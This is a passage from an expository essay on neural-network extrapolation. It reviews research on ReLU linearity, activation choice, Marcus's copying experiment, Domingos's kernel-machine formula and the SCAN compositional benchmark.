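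The difficulty is that small errors grow. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the learner fits a polynomial of degree n. In a bound discussed by Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, the error between −w and w can exceed the typical error on the training range by a factor of up to

n × (w + √(w² − 1))ⁿ.

For w = 2 and n = 10, the factor is about 5 million. A lower degree keeps it manageable, but then the fit improves much more slowly as the data grow.

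Adcock and colleagues prove that, for some functions of many inputs, the error can shrink as fast on a box somewhat larger than the training range as on the training range itself. They study functions that are analytic in a suitable region and depend less and less strongly on successive inputs. The error on the training range then shrinks like m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of examples and p is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better-behaved functions. If p is ½, ten times the data gives roughly a tenth of the error. The same rate can hold on the larger box even if all the test inputs come from the part outside the training range. For some functions, the box can extend further and further along successive inputs, though the error then shrinks more slowly.

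In practice, the guarantee extends only modestly beyond the training range. For one test function with 32 inputs, the theory covered boxes up to 1.34 times as wide as the training box, although polynomials still improved with more data at 1.8 times. Ordinary trained networks also improved outside their training range with more data. When they learned a formula for an electrical circuit, ten times the data divided the error by about 2.5 on the training range and by about 1.5 on a box 1.3 times as wide. The theorem doesn't explain this, because its networks are handcrafted to imitate polynomials, and whoever builds them must know how far the test inputs will extend. In the sine experiment, an ordinary network failed even though the sine is analytic everywhere, so a smooth target doesn't guarantee that such a network will extrapolate.

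### Phase transitions and tipping points

Physicists would like to extrapolate even where behaviour changes abruptly. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tried to predict one phase of a physical system from data on another, such as the magnetized state of a material from its unmagnetized state. They note that the problem has no answer unless one restricts the candidate rules. For a restricted class, they calculate the largest possible ratio of the average squared error in the test region to that in the training region, without using measurements from the unseen phase. For example, if the truth and the model are both straight lines, with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and test inputs from 2 to 3, the ratio can't exceed about 50.

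The guarantee requires the gap between the truth and the model to belong to the chosen class. This was strictly true in only one of the five systems, but the calculated bound held in all five. In four of them, polynomials and two related methods predicted the unseen phase with errors of 12 percent or less, while a standard network had errors of 23 to 40 percent. In the fifth, a layer of fluid heated from below, the network predicted the temperatures best because they no longer depend on the heating below the transition, and the network's output happens to level off outside its training range. The network still located the transition less accurately than the other methods.

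In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) got networks across such a boundary by adding a sparsity assumption. Their networks learn how a system's state changes over time, and how those changes depend on a control parameter such as the strength of heating. In Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of atmospheric convection, nine numbers describe how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable, and the control parameter affects only one of them. In a standard network, it can affect all nine. Training doesn't determine the extra effects, which grow with the parameter outside the training range and may produce tipping points that the system doesn't have.

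Trede and colleagues penalized surplus effects while training networks only on data from conditions in which Lorenz's model settles into a steady state. The penalized networks reproduced the chaotic behaviour that sets in at higher parameter values, while unpenalized networks did about as well on the training range but failed at the transition. For another system, the network also had to represent separately how the parameter moves the resting point and how it alters the rates of change around it. The method assumes that the parameter enters the true equations in a simple way and in few places. It also fits a formula to the networks' learned settings and extends it to new parameter values, which requires a further assumption about how those settings vary with the parameter.

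In all these successes, someone supplied an assumption that suited the problem, such as few relevant features, a known period or a low-degree polynomial. People also rely on such assumptions when they expect emeralds to stay green. An ordinary network has an inductive bias too, which comes from its architecture, starting weights and gradient descent, although nobody states it explicitly. Logic alone therefore can't show that such networks only interpolate. Whether they extrapolate correctly depends on which of the many rules that fit the training data gradient descent tends to find, and on how often that rule is right outside the data.

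## What does a trained network output outside its training range?

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites two early papers, both from 1992, as evidence that feed-forward networks extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials. One is by Haley and Soloway. The other, Barnard and Wessels's *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, is weaker evidence for that claim because it discusses networks that had behaved strangely in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels blamed a mismatch between the application and the technique, not the networks, and related it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. People seem to do better on simple functions. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, describes an experiment by DeLosh and colleagues in which people continued linear, exponential and quadratic functions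 beyond the range they had practised on, but a neural network could not do this adequately.

When a network fails to extrapolate correctly, its output depends largely on the type of units it uses. The outputs of ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines outside the training range.

### Why ReLU networks go straight

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. The output is a weighted sum of these, so its graph is a chain of straight segments with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Beyond the last kink, the output continues along the same straight line. The finished nine-weight network for "exclusive or" likewise has its last kink at x₁ + x₂ = 1, and from there on its output is 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which gives −4 for the input (3, 3).

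Any finite ReLU network therefore becomes linear eventually, but the last kink could be far from the training data, and the network could do almost anything before it. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues concerns how soon the output straightens. Choose a direction v from the origin and move outwards along it, so that the input is tv for larger and larger t. The slope of the output over a further step of length h is

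(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h.

This slope approaches a fixed number that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the two shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on the gap to a tenth.

The proof assumes a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, random starting weights of a suitable size, and infinitely small gradient steps. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to a simpler method whose result has an explicit formula. No real network meets these assumptions, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in those predictions, which became straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

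Suppose the target is y = x² and the training inputs lie between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the target is 9 and its slope is 6. A network that fits well and continues the slope at the edge will predict

9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

At x = 10 the network predicts 51, but the true value is 100. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², so it depends only on the distance from the edge of the training range at x = 3. At x = 4 the network predicts 15 instead of 16, which may be good enough. At x = 100 it predicts 591 instead of 10,000.

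More data from inside the range would hardly improve the network's output outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted this same function with networks of twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve kinks. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 increased the number of kinks in use only from 10 to 12, but reduced the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra points mainly improved the placement of the kinks. There are no training points beyond 3 to guide that placement, so extra data can at best bring the final slope closer to 6.

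In Xu and colleagues' tests on other targets, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings, and under suitable settings they also extrapolated the sum of the absolute values of the inputs. That sum has kinks, but it doubles when all the inputs double, so it follows a straight line in every direction from the origin. These results are what one would expect from Theorem 1.

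### When a straight line is right

Even with a linear target, successful extrapolation depends on where the training inputs lie. The functions y = x and y = |x| agree for every positive x, and a ReLU network can represent both, so training examples with positive x don't determine which function is correct for negative x.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues excludes this ambiguity by requiring the support of the training distribution to contain a connected region with a point in every direction from the origin, such as a box around the origin. If the target is linear, the network then converges to it as the number of examples grows, even for inputs arbitrarily far away. With d input variables, 2d well-chosen examples are enough, such as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for two variables. In experiments with ordinary networks, the error was small when the data covered all directions and much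 larger when some variables took only one sign or one variable never varied.

Theorem 2 relies on the same idealized training as Theorem 1, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular network will continue a line correctly. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the logarithms of planets' orbits, where the true relation is a straight line, and the network did not continue that line correctly.

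Rocha and colleagues state the conditions more generally. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must reveal every piece of it. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing zero extrapolates with essentially no error. It could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it would not produce the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues also claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is plausible for inputs arbitrarily far away, but too strong for extrapolation in general. The straight line that gives 15 instead of 16 at x = 4 is still a useful prediction, even though it is not equivalent to a parabola.

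Straight lines are also more useful than they sound, because a designer can build the non-linear part of a problem into the network and leave only a linear part to be learned. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest paths in a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links of various lengths. A graph neural network stores some numbers for each node and repeatedly updates them from the numbers of its neighbours, using the same small feed-forward network everywhere. A classical method for finding shortest paths, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, works similarly:

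distance to u = the smallest value, over all neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the link from v to u).

If one of a node's neighbours is at distance 4 with a link of length 3, and another is at distance 2 with a link of length 6, the shortest distance to the node is the smaller of 7 and 8. When a graph network has the minimum built in, its learned part only has to add two numbers. The more common design sums the neighbours' contributions, so the learned part would have to make up for the missing minimum, which is not a linear task. The choice made less difference on graphs like those in training. On graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths, the networks with a built-in minimum did well and those with a sum did not.

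Changing the inputs can achieve the same thing. In another experiment, graph networks that predicted the motion of several bodies under gravity extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues then gave them, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. These inputs add no new information, but the networks then have only a roughly linear function to learn, and their predictions improved.

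Diverse training data still mattered. Networks trained to find the largest number of links at any node did worse when the training graphs were rings, where every node has exactly two links. The larger limitation is that the designer has to know the right non-linearity beforehand, and one such as Newton's inverse-square law already contains most of the physics the network would need to learn.

### Other units, other continuations

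Sigmoid and tanh units are S-shaped and level off at both ends, and so do networks built from them. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side. The constants depend on the trained weights, so they need not be close to any sensible answer. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The error is unbounded because x² keeps growing while the output does not, although Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded and therefore consider this a gentler failure than that of ReLUs. At x = 10, a plateau of 23 is 77 too low, while the straight line is 49 too low.

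Modern language models often use GELU, a smoother variant of the ReLU. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input, so its output is close to the input for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Each unit grows on only one side, but Rocha and colleagues found that the whole network usually grows on both. In their network of 64 GELU units trained on x², 34 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, and the other 30 grew to the left. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, while x² is 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew on both sides. Xu and colleagues proved their theorem only for ReLUs, but these measurements suggest that GELU networks behave much the same far from the data.

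A network can extrapolate a function that its units resemble, so choosing the units is another way of assuming something about the function's shape. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks continued a tanh function correctly if the training range was wide enough, but failed on other functions. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic function with two layers but failed with four, because each additional layer squares again and the network can then represent polynomials up to degree eight. Cosine units suited cosine targets but were hard to train with more than a few inputs.

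Dakhmouche and Gorji wanted to explain why large pretrained forecasting models do well over short periods but struggle to beat simple linear or seasonal formulas over long ones. They contrast these models with physical laws. A network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly, yet the Navier–Stokes equations describe both. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues similarly note in *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) that Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbital period was twice as long as any Newton knew.

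Dakhmouche and Gorji propose that networks can't follow many kinds of function indefinitely because they repeat one kind of building block. They compared a standard sigmoid network with a sum of smaller sigmoid networks of different depths. Outside the training range, the more varied design reduced the mean squared error from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine and from 0.22 to 0.15 on a quadratic, but increased it from 0.002 to 0.008 on tanh. On electricity data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasts, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

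The new design does much better on the sine, but it still consists of sigmoid units, so by the same theorem its output must level off further out. The large forecasting models are transformers, which normally use GELU units. The theorem doesn't cover those units, so it can explain at best part of why these models fail.

### Marcus's even numbers

When a network's output levels off or goes straight, it fails to continue a trend. Marcus's copying experiment, first published in 1998, shows a different problem, which arises when an input never varies in training. His network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and had to reproduce a ten-digit binary number. When he trained it on all 1,024 such numbers, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which all end in 0, and then gave it ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of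 hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. In informal tests, people given a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

The calculation behind gradient descent explains the failure. The total input to a hidden unit is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b.

As in the nine-weight network, the error's slope with respect to w₁₀ is the error's slope with respect to z multiplied by the weight's input, x₁₀. For every even number, x₁₀ is 0, so the slope with respect to w₁₀ is 0 however large the error, and gradient descent leaves w₁₀ at its random starting value.

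A second obstacle is that the last output unit's target was 0 in every example, so it learned to output 0 whatever the input. The other nine output units learned to copy, but the last unit did not learn to do the same, because the weights leading into an output unit change only according to that unit's own error. Marcus accepted that 0 was a reasonable guess, since the last digit had always been 0, but objected that people guess differently.

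Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose networks were among those Marcus criticized, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted the result but thought it harmless, because animals fail in the same way. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the neurons that respond to them. The comparison fits an input that a network has never used. But Marcus had also trained a network to copy all the numbers first, so that it had used every input, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It still didn't reverse odd numbers correctly.

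### Sharing weights across positions

A better solution is to change the network. A convolutional layer, standard in image-recognition networks, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the input. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) compared a convolutional layer with an ordinary one on the task of copying five-digit binary numbers. Neither network had hidden units, and both were trained on the 16 even numbers. Over 100 training runs, both copied all the even numbers correctly. On the odd numbers, the ordinary layer averaged 12 percent accuracy and the convolutional layer 100 percent.

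The convolutional layer learns to copy digits at the first four positions and uses the same weights for the fifth. It can compute strictly fewer functions than the ordinary layer, and it extrapolates better because it can't represent a rule that treats the last digit differently from the others.

Mitchell and colleagues had earlier found three other solutions. The simplest was to represent the digit 1 as 0 and the digit 0 as 1. The last input is then always 1 in training, so its weights do change, and in a linear network without added constants the even numbers are enough to determine all the weights. The mean squared error on odd numbers fell from 0.99 to about 0.00001. They call this a "cheap hack" because it would fail if more than one digit were constant. They prefer converting the digits to a single number and fitting a straight line, which works for numbers of any size but avoids the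 original difficulty. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, also found that how inputs are represented markedly affects how well networks extrapolate on copying tasks.

The assumption can be a preference applied during training rather than a rigid part of the design. *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations* (2020) reports that an ordinary network can learn relations of sameness in a way that generalizes if training favors certain weights. The network could still learn unrelated patterns unless this preference was very strong.

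A critic of earlier drafts of Marcus's paper had already suggested such a solution, a device that moves along the string and passes one digit at a time through the same connection. Marcus agreed that it would work, but argued that it merely implements the instruction "copy each digit", and so offers no alternative to the view that minds manipulate symbols. That may be a fair point about psychology, but the claim that feed-forward networks can't extrapolate is still wrong, because a convolutional network is feed-forward and gradient descent found its weights from even numbers alone. The designer did supply the assumption that all positions are alike. People seem to make the same assumption, and Mitchell and Bowers point out that people would also struggle if each position used its own arbitrary symbols and the output scrambled their order.

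Similar assumptions can help with language. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Mitchell and colleagues tested a network that classifies pairs of sentences. It recognized 86 percent of the contradictions in a test set, but only 78 percent when they swapped the sentences in each pair. A version designed to treat both orders alike when judging contradictions recognized 86 percent in the original order and 85 percent after the swap. Its accuracy on the whole test set was slightly lower than the original network's, at 85.95 percent compared with 86.71 percent.

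### Drifting towards one answer

The experiments on simple functions suggest that a network's outputs become more extreme as its inputs become less familiar. With images and text, the opposite often happens. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tend to move towards a constant answer, which is often close to the best one the network could give without using the input. For a network trained on squared error, that best answer is the average of the training targets. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a digit classifier would give each digit a probability of about 10 percent.

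Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers across eight datasets and three loss functions. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and they trained others on clean images and tested them on noisy or blurred ones. They measured unfamiliarity by the average confidence of a separate, simple classifier trained to tell test data from training data. This score is 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier can separate them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant answer.

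This seems to happen because signals from unfamiliar images weaken as they pass through the network. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to a few combinations of features that are common in the training data, and unfamiliar images match these combinations less well. The output then comes mostly from the constants added in each layer, which Kang and colleagues found add up to something close to the best constant answer. They also proved that signals from unfamiliar inputs can easily shrink in this way in simplified networks.

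There were exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. When Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages, its predictions moved towards the constant, but when they added speckled noise, it predicted higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains something the network has learned to detect.

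Falling back on a constant is not correct extrapolation, but it can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards in a task where the right label earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so the best constant prediction favours declining. As the images became noisier, the networks declined more often, and they earned more than standard classifiers, which went on naming classes.

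Networks can drift towards a constant instead of growing along straight lines as in Theorem 1. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to features that keep outputs in bounds, such as probabilities that can't exceed 1 and layers that rescale the signals. These features may contribute, but Kang and colleagues saw signals weaken similarly in networks without rescaling layers, and saw networks that predict unbounded quantities drift towards the constant.

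A more complete explanation is that the inputs are unfamiliar in different ways. In Theorem 1, the input grows along a fixed direction, as when every pixel value is multiplied by 10, then by 100. The images that Kang and colleagues used had unfamiliar content but ordinary pixel values, and their proofs cover only inputs up to a fixed size. The same network can show both effects. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by exactly 100. If a normal photograph gives an output of 5 and a blurred one gives 0.02, multiplying the blurred photograph's pixel values by 100 raises its output to 2.

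The difference affects a classifier's confidence. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities using the differences between them. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73 percent, while scores of 20 and 10 give it more than 99.99 percent. A network can therefore assign a label with near certainty to an image scaled far beyond the training range, even though noise in an image of ordinary brightness tends to lower the same network's confidence.

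A language model can't receive a scaled-up input of this kind because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Its input can still have an unfamiliar order, combination or number of tokens, and straight-line growth doesn't determine the model's output in those cases.

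## Is a trained network only a weighted comparison with its training examples?

The failures described so far depend on a network's units, inputs or design, so a better design might avoid them. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made an argument that applies to every design. He derived a formula for the output of any network trained by gradient descent and concluded that deep networks are roughly equivalent to kernel machines, an older method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". If he is right, a network only compares new inputs with stored examples, and the interpolation claim seems to follow.

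### Two kernel machines

A kernel machine compares a new input x with every training input xᵢ and adds up the results:

y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Each training example has a weight aᵢ, which training sets, and b is a constant.

Suppose the training examples pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and 3 with 6, and b is zero. Let the kernel be 1 for identical inputs and halve with each unit of distance between inputs. The weights 0, 4/3 and 16/3 then reproduce all three targets. For the input 2, for example, the sum is 0 × ½ + 4/3 × 1 + 16/3 × ½ = 4. At 2.5 the machine gives about 4.7, close to the 5 that doubling would give. Beyond 3, the output halves with each unit because all the similarities do. It is 3 at x = 4 and about 0.05 at x = 10, where doubling would give 8 and 20.

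Now let the kernel be the product of the two inputs, x × xᵢ, and let the weights be 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. At x = 10 the output is

1/7 × 10 + 2/7 × 20 + 3/7 × 30 = 20,

and it is exactly 2x for every other input too. Both machines compare the new input with the same three examples, but the first fails outside their range and the second is right at any distance.

### Domingos's formula

The derivation follows the effect of one gradient step on the output for a new input x. Write sⱼ(x) for the slope of that output with respect to weight j, and L′ᵢ for the slope of the loss on training example i with respect to the network's output. A step of size ε changes weight j by

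−ε × Σᵢ L′ᵢ sⱼ(xᵢ).

If the step is small, this moves the output for x by sⱼ(x) times as much. Adding up over all the weights, and collecting the terms that belong to each example, gives

change in y(x) = −ε × Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) sⱼ(xᵢ).

Researchers call Kₜ the tangent kernel. It is large when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, and zero when no weight affects both.

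The unfinished nine-weight network for "exclusive or" is an example. Only the training example (1, 1) had an error, with L′ = 2, and the step size was 0.01. The tangent kernel of (1, 1) with itself is 12, so the output for (1, 1) should fall by 0.01 × 2 × 12 = 0.24, and it fell from 1 to 0.76. The kernel of (1, 1) with (0, 1) is 7, so the output for (0, 1) should fall by 0.14, and it fell from 1 to 0.86. (This counts h₂ as active at (0, 1), where the step just switches it on.) The kernel with the distant input (3, 3) is 32, so training on (1, 1) moved the output for (3, 3) by 0.64, nearly three times as much as it moved the output for (1, 1).

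With tiny steps, the changes over the whole of training add up to

final y(x) = starting y(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ along the path that the weights take during training. He then sets aᵢ to the average of −L′ᵢ along this path, weighted by the tangent kernel, and b to the starting output. The result looks just like a kernel machine:

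y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

### Does it follow that networks only interpolate?

The formula led Domingos to describe a network's weights as a superposition of its training examples, and to doubt that deep learning discovers new representations of data. He also thought the formula helped explain why networks can perform much worse as an input moves away from the nearest training example. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, took the theorem to imply that a network trained by gradient descent can only interpolate its training data.

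That would follow if the kernel always faded with distance, as in the first machine above, but it doesn't have to. In the simplest network, y = wx, the slope of the output with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is x × xᵢ throughout training. If w starts at zero, gradient descent on the three examples produces exactly the second machine, weights included. Domingos's theorem covers this network, which doubles every number correctly.

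The word "interpolation" is misleading here because the formula gives a weighted sum whose weights needn't add up to 1, so the output can be far larger than any training target. Domingos pointed out that inputs can be far apart and still be close as measured by the kernel, and gave the peaks of a sine wave as an example.

### Are networks really kernel machines?

In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights aᵢ are fixed once training ends. Domingos acknowledged that in his formula they depend on the new input x, because the average that defines them uses the tangent kernel between x and xᵢ. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore don't count his construction as a kernel method in the traditional sense in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021). This matters because almost any function fits the form if the weights may vary with x. For example, a₁ can be the function divided by K(x, x₁),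 with the other weights set to zero.

Courtois and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping at the integral, before Domingos introduces the averages. In the integral, the errors L′ᵢ don't depend on x, and at each moment the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. But the network's starting output remains as a separate term. It comes from the random initial weights and, unlike the constant b in an ordinary kernel machine, varies with the input.

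Some networks meet the strict definition of a kernel machine. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) proved that a classifier trained with ordinary, finite steps is exactly a kernel machine if its outputs are taken to be the logarithms of its probabilities and are the same for every input at the start of training. They met the second condition by starting the last layer's weights at zero. Atanasov and colleagues found that networks with small starting weights come close to being kernel machines when the training inputs vary equally in all directions, but less close on ordinary data. The technical objection therefore doesn't refute Domingos's conclusion for every network, and the question of where the kernel comes from is more important.

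### A learned measure of similarity

The user of a kernel machine normally chooses the kernel before training. A network's tangent kernel depends on its current weights, so it changes as the network learns. It stays fixed only in special cases, such as linear models and the infinitely wide networks assumed in the theorems about ReLU extrapolation.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) measured how much this matters by freezing the tangent kernel at various points in training and continuing with the frozen version. A kernel frozen 15 to 45 percent of the way through training did essentially as well as the fully trained network, so much of what the network had learned was in the kernel.

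*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* shows the change in a small example. A network learned to distinguish points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance included both classes. As training went on, the 100 nearest by the tangent kernel, adjusted for the size of the slopes, increasingly belonged to the same class.

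As Domingos would reply, gradient descent still only selects among features that the architecture makes available. But that selection can determine whether the network extrapolates, and it need not favour nearby examples. Bell and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to separate three clusters of points and found that its kernel values did not track ordinary distance. In most directions the values rose as inputs moved away from the data, whereas similarity in the first machine faded. The network's predictions in those regions were confident and stable, though not necessarily correct.

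### Filling in shapes

Courtois and colleagues tested whether networks could learn a simple rule exactly. The input was a row of 128 positions, some of them marked, and the output had to be 1 wherever the number of marks so far was odd. The 1s therefore fill the gap between the first and second marks, the third and fourth, and so on. The researchers designed a convolutional network that could represent the rule and trained it on 10,000 rows with 10 marks each.

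A wide enough version learned the rule. Its error was about 10⁻⁷ on 100,000 rows with 20 marks, which the training source could never produce. Narrower versions failed unless they started very near the solution. When Courtois and colleagues added more layers, the error was about 10⁻³ on rows with 10 marks and 10⁻² on rows with 20. When a standard image network filled in two-dimensional outlines, its output overlapped with the correct shapes by 99.8 percent, but by only 51 percent on one much more intricate shape.

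They took these results as support for Domingos, since even a network with a suitable structure usually failed to learn the exact rule. The experiments show that success is fragile and not guaranteed. But the first network handled twice as many marks as any of its training rows contained, so it was not confined to interpolating between them. Domingos's formula would not have helped predict which version would succeed, because it has the same form for all of them.

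Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, tested the formula outside the training range. They trained a small network on 20 points between −2 and 2, then compared its outputs with the formula's at four inputs inside the range and four outside. After they corrected for finite step size, the remaining mismatch shrank with the square of the step size both inside and outside the range, though it was larger outside. The formula can therefore describe a network's outputs beyond its training range, whether or not those outputs are correct.

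### Missing digits, printed digits and letters

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends Domingos's theorem to the training methods engineers use, which estimate each step from a random batch of examples. The formula holds for the average output over many training runs, with an error that shrinks as the step size decreases. The proof requires smooth units, so it does not fully cover ReLUs.

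The paper concludes from its experiments that networks primarily memorize and interpolate within their training distribution. In one experiment, a network was trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 but not 5 to 9. Each image has a list of slopes sⱼ, one per weight, and a two-dimensional map of these lists showed five clear clusters for the digits 0 to 4. The unseen digits formed no distinct clusters, not even the 7s, which resemble 1s.

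This shows that the learned features suited the digits in training. It is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the network had never received a label for a 5 or a 7, so training did not push it to separate them. The evidence is also a plot that reduces many dimensions to two, which can hide structure. A more direct test would measure whether the network needs fewer examples to learn the digit 7 than an untrained network does.

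In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on printed ones. It recognized 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 with relatively high accuracy, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher where printed and handwritten digits were more similar, as measured by the kernel. Recognizing most of the digits in a new style is partial success, although the paper describes the network's performance outside its training domain as poor. The letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to all the handwritten digits, which seems appropriate because no digit would be a correct answer for a letter.

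The paper's clearest example of failure is a network with six ReLU units, trained to learn y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit computes max(0, x − bᵢ), so it switches on when x exceeds bᵢ. When all six units started with bᵢ = 1, the error on test inputs fell steadily. When one started with bᵢ = 2 instead, the test error stayed higher. That unit was off for every training input, so gradient descent never changed its weights, as with the constant digit in Marcus's copying network. For inputs above 2, the unit switches on and adds its untrained contribution to the network's output.

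In Domingos's formula, this contribution belongs to the starting output, not to the comparison with training examples. If the unit's output weight had started at zero, it would have stayed there and added no error. The example illustrates a limit of gradient descent, which does not change weights that affect a new output but have no effect on any training output. Experiments with small networks on simple tasks can show that this happens, but not how often it matters in large networks.

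### What the theorem leaves open

Domingos notes that his result also covers every convex learning problem, a class that includes fitting a straight line by least squares. The straight line that Aguilar and colleagues fitted to planets' orbits is therefore a kernel machine, yet it extrapolated to larger orbits far better than their network did. By his argument, both models are at least approximately weighted comparisons with the training orbits, so that can't be what made the network fail. Predicting such a failure requires knowing how the network's kernel behaves for larger orbits, which the theorem doesn't determine.

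## Can a network apply a learned rule to new combinations and longer problems?

Domingos's formula has the same form whether or not a network has learned a general rule, so only experiments can show whether it has. A rule such as addition applies to any pair of numbers of any length, so a network that has learned the rule, and not just a set of answers, should be able to add new pairs of numbers and numbers longer than those in its training data.

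The best-known argument that networks can't apply a learned rule to new combinations comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They noted that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange. They argued that a network has only units that activate one another, through connections whose strengths reflect what tended to occur together in training.

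Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on six units: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating, and Sally as patient. The same six units would represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A unit for "John as the one who loves Mary" would remove the ambiguity, but a network that relied on such units would need about as many of them as there are sentences.

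Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could avoid this problem by implementing a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that manipulates symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which networks either fail to explain how thought works or explain it by implementing the symbolic system they were meant to replace. The dilemma matters for psychology, but a network that implemented symbolic rules would still extrapolate. The practical question is whether gradient descent finds weights that implement such rules.

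### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. A network had to translate each command into actions, so that "jump twice" became JUMP JUMP and "jump left" became LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network. Recurrent networks have internal loops, so they aren't feed-forward. The table gives the best average accuracy on each test.

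| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test mostly required new combinations of familiar phrases, and networks learned to handle these from surprisingly few examples. One network trained on about 840 commands, 4 percent of the total, got 93 percent of the others right.

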